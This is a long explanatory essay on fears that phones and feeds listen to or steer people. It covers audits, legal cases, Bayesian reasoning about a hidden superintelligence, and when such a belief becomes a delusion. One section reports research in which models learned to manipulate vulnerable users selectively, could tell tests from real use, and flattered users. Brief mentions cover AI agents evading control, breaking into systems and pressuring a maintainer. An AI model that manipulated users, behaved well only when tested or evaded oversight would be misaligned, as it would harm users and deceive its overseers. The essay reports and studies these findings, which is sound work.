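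Newer traffic studies mostly look for data other than audio. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) recorded personal data leaving 2,611 Android apps, each of which ran for two minutes untouched and three minutes with automated tapping. For *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026), a person typed the same scripted information into 20 fertility-tracking apps over eight sessions. *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) describes earlier traffic studies as searching for items such as location and personal identifiers. The Northeastern study therefore still seems to be the main large test for audio, and it is eight years old. Since then, Apple and Google have added a light or icon that appears when an app uses the microphone. This makes it harder for an app to listen secretly, but it won't do much to reassure people who distrust Apple or Google itself.

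In The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018), Christo Wilson, one of the Northeastern researchers, called the worry that had prompted the study "probably a rational fear". He reasoned that phones have microphones and cameras that apps can use, and that companies collect a lot of data from phones.

### Cox Media Group's "Active Listening"

In 2023 the American broadcaster Cox Media Group began telling small businesses that it could identify buyers from their casual conversations in real time, as people had feared. *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, a complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission issued in August 2026, quotes Cox's website: "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI." Salespeople asked customers where they would like the company to listen. If a customer had doubts, staff named Amazon, Google and Samsung among the supposed sources of voice data.

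People who read that website in 2023 had a decent reason to conclude that phones listen, since a well-known company was advertising the service. According to the FTC, though, the service used no voice data. Cox was reselling email lists from data brokers, firms that trade in personal information, at a large markup. It had promised to reach customers within 10 or 20 miles, but the lists covered the whole country.

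The programmer Simon Willison had similarly guessed in September 2024 that "active listening" was a fancy name for ordinary advert targeting and that the marketing team had taken the metaphor too far. He recalled this guess after the case became public (Willison, 2026).

Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two partner firms agreed to pay $25,000 each. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that Cox did not admit wrongdoing and said it had relied on a supplier's marketing materials. Because the companies settled, no court tested the FTC's account. But the FTC said that real listening without proper consent would have broken the law, so it had no obvious motive to overlook it. The case shows that this service was fake, but it doesn't rule out that other companies listen.

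### The Siri settlement

Owners of Apple devices who sued over its voice assistant Siri said they had seen adverts for things such as Air Jordan trainers or a surgical procedure after talking about them. Apple's $95 million settlement of the case looks at first like stronger evidence for the belief. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* traces the case to July 2019, when an anonymous contractor told the Guardian that Siri often switched on by accident, sometimes at the sound of a zip, and that contractors heard the private conversations it recorded. Apple stopped the review programme within a week and later apologised.

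Apple acknowledged that contractors had listened to Siri audio but denied the advertising claim. In a statement quoted by The Record, it said it had "never used Siri data to build marketing profiles" and had never sold the data to anyone. CBS News' *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?* reports that owners received payments in January 2026, mostly around $8 per device. That month Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about its own assistant, also denying wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026).

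Companies settle lawsuits for many reasons, including the expense of a trial and what it might reveal. So neither the payments nor the denials show whether the recordings led to adverts. But the accidental recordings did happen, so a person who suspected that a stranger had overheard them could have been right.

The claim that phones routinely listen in order to choose adverts has very little support. Companies have many other ways to choose the same advert. Someone who talks about a holiday in Portugal has often searched for flights already, and may have forgotten doing so. The friend they were talking to may look up hotels that evening, and a company that knows the two phones are often in the same place can infer that their owners have similar interests. Location data of this kind is for sale. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) mentions an order from May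 2026 that stops the data broker Kochava from selling precise locations tied to sensitive places without explicit consent.

### Audits with artificial accounts

In an algorithm audit, outsiders test how a platform behaves by controlling or recording its inputs and recording its outputs. One version uses artificial accounts that differ in a single trait. For example, to test whether a video app shows more clips about lost friends to people who seem lonely, researchers could set up 40 new accounts with the same age, location and hours of use. For a week, 20 accounts linger on videos about loneliness and 20 on videos about kitchen repairs. Then all 40 watch every clip for the same number of seconds while the researchers count the clips about lost friends that each account is shown.

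Two accounts that behave identically will still get somewhat different feeds, because the platform runs experiments and its supply of videos keeps changing. Researchers therefore compare the difference between the groups of accounts with the differences within each group. They also have to keep old data from affecting the results. For *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of AI assistants that work in a web browser, the researchers opened a new browser profile for each run and deleted the test account's history before each experiment.

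The method can test smart speakers too. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) compared the adverts shown to invented personas that had used an Amazon Echo in different ways. It found that as many as 41 advertisers matched their user identifiers with Amazon's, and these advertisers did the same with 247 other companies. This was large-scale tracking, but the data came from people's interactions with the device rather than from overheard conversations.

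In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 experiments with artificial accounts over 27 weeks. They first trained each account on videos from one party. Republican-trained accounts then received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than Democratic-trained accounts did. Differences in the videos' likes, views and shares did not explain the gap.

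An audit like this can detect bias but can't show whether anyone intended it. The test accounts also imitate people poorly. They have no friends or years of past activity, and a platform that recognises them could treat them differently. Because no person watches the videos, the audit also can't show whether the bias changed anyone's mind.

### Data donated by real users

Researchers can avoid the first of those problems by asking real people for their records. European law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and TikTok, for example, lets users download a list of the videos they have watched. Volunteers pass the file to researchers, usually after removing anything they want to keep private.

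In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere and colleagues used files from 347 people to check whether each video shared a feature, such as its creator or a hashtag, with videos the person had already engaged with. By that measure, 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos in a person's feed drew on known interests. The rest looked more like exploration, which supports the earlier point that some clips reach viewers for reasons unrelated to anything they did.

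Donated data records what a real person saw, but people who volunteer may be more curious or more suspicious than other users. The data doesn't show what the platform left out or why the platform showed a particular video. It also comes from the company under investigation, so researchers would need screen recordings or browser software to check that it is complete.

### Randomised changes to feeds

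To learn whether a feed changes people, researchers have to change it for a randomly chosen group and compare that group with the others. If the groups are large enough, random assignment evens out their other differences. Some experiments, such as those on Meta's platforms around the 2020 election, need the company's help. Others use a browser extension to reorder posts after they arrive, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X in 2024, so the company has no say in the design.

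A browser extension doesn't work in the phone app, where most people scroll. The experiments usually last weeks, but a slow effect could take years to appear. The volunteers' friends also keep their usual feeds, so the results may miss anything that happens only when a whole community's feeds change together.

The groups also have to be big enough, and there is a handy rule for that:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

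Here n is the number of people needed in each group, δ is the difference the researchers hope to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. With that many people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

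Suppose half of all people would vote for a proposal, and a feed raises this to 51%. For a yes-or-no question near 50%, the variance σ² is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the difference δ is 0.01. So n is 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0001, or 40,000 people per group. Halving δ makes n four times as large.

| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 40,000 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 |
| 50% to 60% | 400 |
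| 50% to 70% | 100 |

Suppose a hidden influence raises the chance that a person says yes to a certain kind of choice from 50% to 51%. If she made one such choice a day and could switch the influence on and off at random, she would need 80,000 days, or about 219 years, to detect it. A platform with 100 million daily users could run the same test in a day on fewer than one user in a thousand. Measured in standard deviations, this shift is the same size as the largest effect in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment.

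If feeds commonly influenced people strongly enough for them to notice within a few weeks, a study with only a hundred volunteers in each group would probably detect it.

A study that averages results across 80,000 users would not detect somebody targeting just one of them, though. Testing that suspicion requires evidence from the person's own devices and accounts, as it would for any other kind of stalking.

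### Detecting coordinated accounts

Some hidden influence comes from groups of accounts that pretend to be unconnected. To find these groups, researchers collect public posts and link any two accounts that repeatedly share the same web addresses, images or wording at nearly the same time. They suspect coordination in clusters with unusually strong links.

If people posted a popular link at random times of day, the chance of two accounts posting it within a minute of each other would be about 1 in 720. One such match means nothing, but five independent matches would have a probability of about 1 in 190 trillion. That figure applies only if the matches are independent, and two strangers who follow the same news alerts may share the same stories within a minute of each other every morning.

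In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity in the Run-Up to the 2024 U.S. Election* (2025), Cinus and colleagues applied this approach to X, Facebook and Telegram. They found groups of accounts acting together within and across platforms, including some that systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media on Telegram and X.

The method detects coordination, which is often innocent. Fans of a band or members of a trade union may agree to post the same message at the same time. The method also misses careful operators, who can wait a random time before posting and have a chatbot reword each message. Dark Clark, with its real staff and real interviews, would be hard to find this way. Researchers often can't tell who is behind a cluster because they can rarely see the registration details and internet addresses that a platform holds.

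### Detecting AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text usually give a passage a score. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to produce more predictable words than people do. Others learn the differences between AI and human writing from thousands of examples.

Early detectors of AI-written text were unreliable. OpenAI's detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it in July 2023. That year, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average, apparently because the writers used a narrower range of words. Some later detectors are much more accurate, and so are some people. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited people who often used ChatGPT for writing tasks and asked them to judge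 whether each of 300 articles was written by AI. The majority vote of five of these readers misclassified only one article.

It is much harder to tell whether AI wrote a two-line comment than a whole article. When AI text is rare, a detector's false alarms can also outnumber its correct flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments on a forum are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of human comments. It will flag 90 AI comments and 495 human ones, so about 85% of its flags are false. Even if the false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, about a third of the flags would be false. A detector's score can justify a closer look at an account, but it is poor grounds for accusing someone of being a machine.

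Finding that AI wrote something doesn't show hidden influence either. Plenty of people use a chatbot to tidy up their own opinions.

### Testing whether a model manipulates its users

Developers and outside researchers also test the models behind chatbots directly, for example by sending a model a fixed set of prompts and scoring the replies. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran and colleagues put 660 prompts to 14 models and had other models check the answers for unwanted patterns, such as flattering the user, encouraging them to keep talking or favouring the developer's own products. They found such patterns in 48% of cases on average. The patterns also included claiming human qualities and producing harmful content, so the figure isn't a rate of manipulation. Other tests measure the effect on people, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their conversations about policy.

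A third approach is to study what behaviour training can produce. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Nobody had instructed the models to do this. Of the results in this area, this one probably comes closest to the system frightened users describe, which singles out vulnerable people and looks harmless to everyone else. But the users were simulated, and the reward was user approval, which companies can combine with other checks.

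The result also shows a weakness in the tests, because the model will pass if the tester behaves like the other 98%. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though not quite as well as people could. This gives some practical support to Bostrom's worry that machines might behave well only while someone is watching. A test of the bare model can also miss how it behaves in a finished product, where a company's instructions might turn it into a character such as Ani.

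### What outsiders can see under EU law

Nearly all of these methods work better with the platform's own data, but the platforms have made some of it harder to get. Twitter, now X, ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on its services, in August 2024.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyse. They can also apply for private data, which might include records of what a recommender system showed to whom. A national regulator checks that the applicants are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data.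 This is often Ireland's regulator, because many companies have their European headquarters there. If the regulator approves the application, it requires the platform to hand over the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

The first route has worked badly. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. The rules had applied to the largest platforms for more than two years before these decisions, and for much of that time researchers lacked data they were legally entitled to.

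The second route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force, so research based on it is at an early stage. It could eventually help answer questions that artificial accounts and donated files can't, such as whether a ranking system treats lonely users differently. Projects must study systemic risks in the EU, meaning dangers to large numbers of people, or the measures platforms take against them. A person who wants to know why one clip appeared on one evening can't apply, but in the EU they can ask the company for a copy of their own data.

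## How to weigh a claim that a hidden superintelligence is at work

If the woman in the kitchen asks for her data, the file probably won't explain the clip about lost friends, so she will still have to judge how likely it is that something was addressing her. Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when they see only part of the evidence and suspect someone is deceiving them.

### Comparing explanations

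*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects Heuer's advice to CIA analysts. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a common mistake, in which an analyst picks the explanation that seems most likely, finds that the evidence fits it, and looks no further. Most of that evidence usually fits other explanations too, just as a high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness.

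Heuer's remedy has eight steps, but a shorter version is enough for a feed:

1. Say which claim is meant. "Something is behind this" could mean that a superintelligence exists, that someone is hiding it, that it can act through the app, or that it is interested in this person.
2. List the rival explanations, preferably with someone else's help, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities alone.
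3. Write down, before looking, what would count against the claim.
4. Take one observation at a time and ask how probable it would be under each explanation.

For the woman, part of the comparison might look like this:

| Observation | Ordinary personalisation | Someone she knows has her password | A superintelligence is steering her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clip matches a private thought | Likely within a month | Likely within a month | Possible |
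| The feed changes when she watches kitchen repairs instead | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| An unknown device appears in her list of logins | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Topics she picked with dice keep turning up | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible |

The list of logins is worth checking first because it takes only a couple of minutes and an intruder in her account would be a serious problem. The matching clip that started the worry barely helps distinguish between the explanations. Every entry in the last column is "possible" because nobody has said what the superintelligence wants or how it behaves. To test the claim, she would have to make it more specific, for instance by saying that the superintelligence reads her thoughts and answers them in her feed.

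Dhami (2019) describes the method as a way to avoid confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Heuer calls it proven, but later tests with working analysts gave mixed results, so it is safer to use it as a checklist than to rely on it to remove the bias.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns the comparison into arithmetic. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives it in this form:

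posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely the claim is relative to its rival before the new observation, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio, used earlier on the real names in Ani's story, is how likely the observation would be if the claim were true, relative to how likely it would be if the rival were true.

Suppose the woman starts with odds of one in a million that a superintelligence is sending her messages, and then a clip strikingly matches her thoughts. By the figures given earlier, a heavy user of a personalised feed has a 99.75% chance of seeing at least one such match in a month by coincidence. Even if a superintelligence were certain to produce such a match, the likelihood ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.9975, or about 1.0025, so her odds would rise to only 1.0025 in a million.

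The match is weak evidence even if she thinks one in a million is an unfairly low starting point. If she started at 10%, she should move only to about 10.02%. The guess about how often coincidences happen matters more. If striking matches were ten times rarer, an ordinary feed would produce one in about 45% of months, and the likelihood ratio could be as high as 2.2. That would take her from 10% to about 20%.

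A month without a match is also evidence. If she believes the superintelligence reliably sends her something every month, one such month should end her belief in that version of the claim.

### A fair test of whether a feed reads thoughts

A useful test needs an outcome that ordinary personalisation would rarely produce. Psychologists have had to design similar tests for claims of extrasensory perception. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated a famous experiment in which people seemed to sense the future. They first got 29 experts to agree on the rules, including 15 who accepted the original result as extrasensory perception and 14 who did not. Participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen would hide a picture, and the computer picked the side only after each guess. Guessing alone should be right 50% of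 the time. Participants were right 53.07% of the time in the original experiment and 49.89% of the time under the agreed rules.

A home test of a feed could follow the same principles. Someone writes a numbered list of 100 topics on paper, such as beekeeping, divorce law and Norwegian trains. Then, on each of 20 days:

1. The person rolls two ten-sided dice in a room without a phone, finds the topic on the list and thinks about it for ten minutes. They tell nobody, and put a note of the topic in a sealed envelope.
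2. A helper who doesn't know the topic opens the person's feed, plays 50 clips for the same number of seconds each and records the screen.
3. A judge who doesn't know the topic either watches the recording and picks the one topic on the list that fits it best.

After the last day they open the envelopes and count the hits. Because the dice choose the topic, the judge has a 1 in 100 chance of a hit each day, whatever the feed contains. A judge who picked cooking every time because the feed was full of recipes would do no better. The helper is there because the person might linger on clips about the drawn topic without meaning to, which would cause the feed to show more of them.

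| Hits in 20 days | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| At least one | 18.2% |
| At least two | 1.7% |
| At least three | 0.1% |

Three or more hits would happen by chance in about one in 1,000 such tests, so three is a reasonable threshold if everyone agrees on it beforehand. A feed that picked up the thought on half the days would almost always reach three hits, but one that did so on one day in ten would reach three only about a third of the time. A failed test is therefore strong evidence against frequent mind-reading but weak evidence against occasional mind-reading.

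### What to conclude from three hits

If the test produces three hits, luck is a poor explanation, but a leak could also explain them. The person might have mumbled the topic near the judge, typed it into a phone by habit, or opened the feed themselves one evening. The table assumes that there was a 5% chance of some such leak, and that a leak would produce three or more hits half the time. It also assumes, generously, that a superintelligence would be certain to produce three or more.

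| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of three or more hits | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 95% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| An ordinary leak of information | 5% | 50% | 96.3% |
| A superintelligence that reads thoughts | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.004% |

The superintelligence is now nearly 40 times as probable as it was, but its probability is still only about 1 in 26,000. The leak is 25,000 times more probable than the superintelligence.

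The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a published case of this kind in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*. Gloria Stewart had guessed 37,100 cards, with a 1 in 5 chance of being right each time. Luck alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses. Her reported score was 9,410, more than 25 standard deviations higher. If luck and telepathy were the only explanations, telepathy would be practically certain. Jaynes still didn't believe in it, because errors in the records, selective reporting or a trick could have produced the same score, and he thought each of these more likely than telepathy. On his reasoning, a more astonishing score mainly makes error or deception more probable. Later investigations added to the evidence for deception.

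People who reason this way can still change their minds, and Jaynes gave examples of how surprising claims win acceptance. Educated people once dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. Then, in 1803, a fall at Laigle in France left fragments that scientists could examine, and they accepted that meteorites were real. Similarly, when Jaynes and a colleague announced a method of data analysis that worked far better than the usual one, nobody believed them at first, so they gave away their computer programs and let doubters try the method on their own data.

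The people testing the feed should repeat the test with a new judge and better precautions, and then let a sceptic run it. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) shows why repetition matters. In one of its precognition studies, people made 127,000 guesses and were right 49.65% of the time, slightly less often than chance would predict. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about once in 77 studies. When the researchers collected another 217,800 guesses, the gap disappeared.

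The home test checks only whether a feed can read thoughts. A feed that scores no hits could still build a detailed profile from what someone watches, shift their political opinions or carry posts from a propaganda operation. A high score wouldn't show who or what was responsible. The test is meant for curious people, because 20 days of checking for signs can harm someone already frightened of their phone.

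### If a superintelligence would hide the evidence

A believer can answer that a superintelligence would notice the dice and the envelopes and act normally for 20 days. This objection deserves a reply because it is a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Heuer also gives the believer some support. He warns analysts not to confuse an unproven explanation with a disproved one, and says they shouldn't expect a well-planned deception to leave evidence readily at hand. Analysts should keep the possibility open at least until a systematic search has found nothing.

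However, the reply also removes the reason for believing the claim. If a superintelligence hides perfectly, the woman's feed looks exactly as it would if there were none. Every observation, including the clip about lost friends, is then equally probable either way, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of the claim stay what they were before she opened the app.

Signs of a hidden superintelligence can't be evidence for it if their absence is counted as evidence too. The German priest Friedrich Spee, who had heard the confessions of condemned women, described this kind of reasoning in a 1631 book on witch trials. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. It also treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt.

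Probability theory rules this out. Let H be the claim and E a sign that may or may not appear:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | no E) × P(no E)

How likely someone thinks a claim is before looking at the evidence must equal the average of how likely they might think it afterwards, weighted by the chance of each result. Suppose the woman thinks the claim is 10% likely and that there is a 50% chance she will see a sign this week. If seeing the sign would raise her estimate to 15%, not seeing it must lower her estimate to 5%. If her estimate would be 15% either way, it should already be 15%.

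Some believers hold a narrower version of the claim, in which the AI hides from researchers but reveals itself to them. If they were right, the striking matches would stop whenever somebody kept a full record. But the matches would also seem to stop if they came from coincidence and selective memory, because a full record includes the misses that people forget. Their fading therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

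### Whether anyone can reason about a smarter adversary

A harder objection is that this arithmetic assumes people can list the possibilities, which they may be unable to do against something cleverer than they are. An essay on LessWrong about paranoia illustrates the problem with the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less, so owners of good cars stop selling, until only bad cars are left. Buyers can fix this by paying for an inspection, but the salesman may also own the inspection company and the company that certifies the inspectors. The author thinks there is no general solution when an adversary can anticipate and corrupt people's checks. On this view, a superintelligence could have shaped the audits and studies that seem to count against it.

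The readers who discussed the essay disagreed about how this affects Bayes' rule. One argued that the rule can't account for an adversary who cheats in ways nobody can describe in advance. Another replied that it works well for the car market, since the seller is just lying about something the buyer can't see. Others pointed out that this is an easy case because the buyer at least knows the lie is about the car's quality. It is much harder when people don't know which of their sources an adversary controls.

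The objection is partly right, because very small probabilities about clever adversaries deserve less trust than the arithmetic alone would justify. The tiny probability in the table above covers only the explanations somebody thought to list, and a careful person should leave some room for others.

This kind of doubt isn't evidence of a superintelligence, though. If something controls everything the woman sees, it also controls the hints that led her to suspect an AI, so those hints are no more trustworthy than the audits. A human prankster could have planted them.

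People can also reason to some extent about something smarter than they are. The reference entry *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. A weaker player couldn't predict its moves, since that would require playing as well as it did, but could confidently predict that it would win. Against an opponent that chose moves at random, using the probabilities the weaker player would have assigned to Deep Blue's, each move would be just as hard to predict, but the weaker player would expect to win. Superior intelligence is therefore easier to recognise in results than in single moves. Someone who thinks an AI has steered them for two years can ask where it has taken them and who gains from that. The answer may be unclear if the AI's aims are strange, but one odd clip, like one chess move, is a poorer guide than the overall result.

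The essay describes three ways to cope with a clever adversary: cutting off sources of information, removing people one doesn't trust, and becoming unpredictable. A commenter noted that doing whatever feels random is risky, because a smarter opponent may see the pattern. Rolling dice avoids this problem by making the choice truly random. In the home test, even a superintelligence couldn't know the day's topic without seeing the dice or reading thoughts, although it could still choose not to respond.

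The other two can do a lot of damage. The author thinks they are often reasonable, even when they look insane from outside, but warns that paranoid people harm those around them and take a long time to recover. American officials who hunted for Soviet spies after the Second World War were right that there were some, and decoded messages published in 1995 confirmed that Julius Rosenberg was one. But their loyalty checks hurt many innocent people. Someone who stops listening to every source that might be compromised also loses the sources that could show them they are wrong.

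### Whether a superintelligence exists

In late 2026, the claim that a superintelligence exists is less far-fetched than it was a year earlier. In Raj (2026), *Superintelligence is arriving*, Meta's Alexandr Wang attributes the remaining gap between AI and people to "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer to a lack of intelligence. On 21 November, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's AI system Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj wrote. The experts in Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

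OpenAI's leaders still talk about superintelligence as something in the future. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how smart a superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. They might say the same if they secretly had one, so this is only mild evidence that they don't.

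Data from inside the companies is more informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly overstate the length of research tasks AI can complete in real work. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI, and finds that the gap between OpenAI's figures and the forecasts grew between June and October 2026. The companies chose what to publish, and Naam notes that Anthropic has released less. Still, a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks should handle messy office work, and the known AI systems often don't. They are clearly better than most people at some things, such as competition mathematics, but they don't meet the definition of a superintelligence.

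### Whether someone could be hiding one

Companies test their models before releasing them, so the most capable system in existence is probably always one that the public can't use. A secret lead of some months is therefore quite likely, but a hidden superintelligence would require a much bigger lead.

Competition makes a very big secret lead harder to explain. In November, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capability and was three points behind on another. A company with a hidden superintelligence would be selling a far weaker product while its rivals' products were about as good as the one it sold. It might do so if the system were dangerous or worth more in secret, but its staff would have to keep quiet and its published data would have to leave the system out. OpenAI has also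 begun to allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who check a company's work from within. How much they limit secrecy depends on what they can see.

In early December, three US government bodies issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the government in urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* called it "kind of a big deal" but held off on a full account until the facts were clearer. The episode suggests that a small group can know about an important advance before everyone else. But it is weak evidence of a hidden superintelligence, because researchers using known AI models, or no AI at all, could have made such an advance, and the people involved responded by warning the public.

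### Whether it could reach one person through a feed

A lack of computing power wouldn't prevent an AI from steering one person. A recommender system already scores thousands of posts for each user, and an ordinary chatbot can read a transcript of a person's whole day in seconds. Training and running the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, which outsiders can find through satellite photographs and building permits. But photographs don't show what is running inside, so a superintelligence could be hidden much more easily on a large company's machines than in a garage.

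It would also need access. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't foresee what a strong chess program will do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Intelligence doesn't give a system access it lacks. To choose the woman's clips, an AI would have to control the app's ranking software. If it belonged to the app's owner, it might already have that control. Otherwise it would have to break in, which is easier to imagine after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. It could also post its own clips and rely on the normal ranking, but then it couldn't be sure that she would see one at the right moment.

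The hardest part of the belief to support is that a superintelligence has singled out the person who holds it. People like the Chinese dissidents, or the software maintainer whom an AI agent pressured, have more reason than most to suspect targeting. For anyone else to be a target, a superintelligence would have to want something from them in particular.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a superintelligence exists, a 50% chance that it is secret if it exists, and a 5% chance that a secret one acts through feeds. If it picks out 50,000 of the world's 5 billion or so internet users, the chance that all this is true and that it has picked the woman is about 1 in 400 million. If it steers every user individually, the chance is 1 in 4,000. But researchers who study thousands of feeds would be much more likely to notice an effect if it steered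 everyone, unless it hid from them as well. The one in a million used earlier lies between these two results, and readers can substitute their own figures.

### Signs that people have proposed

A LessWrong user asked whether companies might already be secretly testing superhuman agents online, and how one could tell. The suggested signs included an anonymous investor who keeps beating the market, a new gaming account that suddenly dominates, and a code repository where one account makes several big, flawless updates a day. A reply asked why anyone with such an agent would expose it by playing silly games, when social media bots already hide behind many accounts and writing styles.

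That is a good objection, and the signs are weak for other reasons too. If a million investors each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 977 of them would beat it ten years in a row by luck. The owners of gaming accounts can use cheats or well-known kinds of game-playing AI. The code repository might have been striking a few years ago, but anyone can now pay for an AI agent that writes code all night. As public systems improve, fewer feats seem to need a secret AI. Even if these signs were real, none of them would connect the hidden agent to anybody's feed.

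### How much known incidents say about unknown ones

Suppose investigators have found ten hidden operations of a certain kind. If they eventually discover half of all such operations, they have probably missed about ten more. If they discover only one in twenty, they have probably missed about 190. Known incidents therefore put a rough limit on operations of a similar kind and skill, but only if someone can estimate the rate of discovery. Operations that are impossible to discover would never be among the ten, so known incidents can't put any limit on a superintelligence that hides perfectly.

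The incidents of 2026 give some indirect evidence about whether a hidden superintelligence was already at work. If AI improves in small steps, one would expect systems to try to evade control and do it badly before any system does it perfectly. The incidents look like such early failures, since people discovered them within days or months from the records the agents left behind. They make it more believable that some future system will conceal itself skilfully, but less likely that one was already doing so perfectly. The argument fails if one company made a sudden leap that nobody else knows about.

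### What should raise the estimate

Further matches in a feed shouldn't raise the estimate much, for the reasons above, and neither should a chatbot's statement that it is secretly a superintelligence. Stronger evidence would be hard to produce by accident and easy for a doubter to check.

A message that claimed to come from a superintelligence could include such evidence. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is extremely hard. Cryptographers have published a 617-digit number called RSA-2048 as a challenge to find its two prime factors. If a chatbot supplied them, anybody could check the answer on a laptop in well under a second. Until recently, correct factors would have been remarkable evidence of a hidden ability, but after the warnings of December 2026, they might have a more ordinary source.

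To show that a hidden superintelligence exists, several insiders would need to provide documents that outside evaluators could confirm. To show that something is steering one person, investigators would need platform records showing clips in that person's feed that the ranking system hadn't chosen. It would also be evidence if separate teams repeated the dice test and kept getting hits after a sceptic had looked for leaks and closed every one found. If a company announced that it had built a superintelligence and proved it, the woman would have good reason to take the idea more seriously, but she would still need evidence from her own account to connect that superintelligence to the clip.

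## How to help a person who is troubled by the belief

A person may need help whether or not the belief is true. Martin, the warehouse worker who thinks his employer is watching him through his router, is losing sleep. His sister can't see what happens inside the router, but she can help him without knowing whether he is right, because she can see that he avoids the canteen and looks exhausted. By contrast, a retired engineer might be sure that a superintelligence picks his videos, but find the idea rather interesting, sleep well and need no help.

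*Beliefs About Delusions* (Bell, Halligan and Ellis, 2003) points out that the traditional tests of a delusion, whether it is false and whether it is bizarre, are hard to apply. In practice, clinicians mostly go by the distress, injury or danger that a belief leads to.

### How clinicians tell worry, conspiracy belief and delusion apart

Bokhari and colleagues describe a range that runs from common worries about privacy, through conspiracy beliefs, to delusions. The same subject might look roughly like this at three points along it:

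| | Proportionate privacy worry | Strongly held conspiracy belief | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Changes with new information | Firm, but the person will argue about evidence | Very firm, and evidence hardly moves it |
| Preoccupation | Comes up now and then | Can fill many evenings | Can fill most of the day |
| Distress | Mild annoyance | Often anger | Often fear, sometimes elation |
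| Self-reference | "They collect everyone's data" | "They are deceiving everyone" | "They are sending this to me" |
| Daily life | Carries on | Mostly carries on, with some family rows | Sleep, work and friendships suffer |

No single row of the table is enough to show that a belief is a delusion. A woman whose former partner really is tracking her phone may be certain that she is a target, terrified, and unable to think about anything else. Clinicians therefore look for other signs of psychosis, such as hearing voices or speech that is hard to follow, and check the facts as far as they can.

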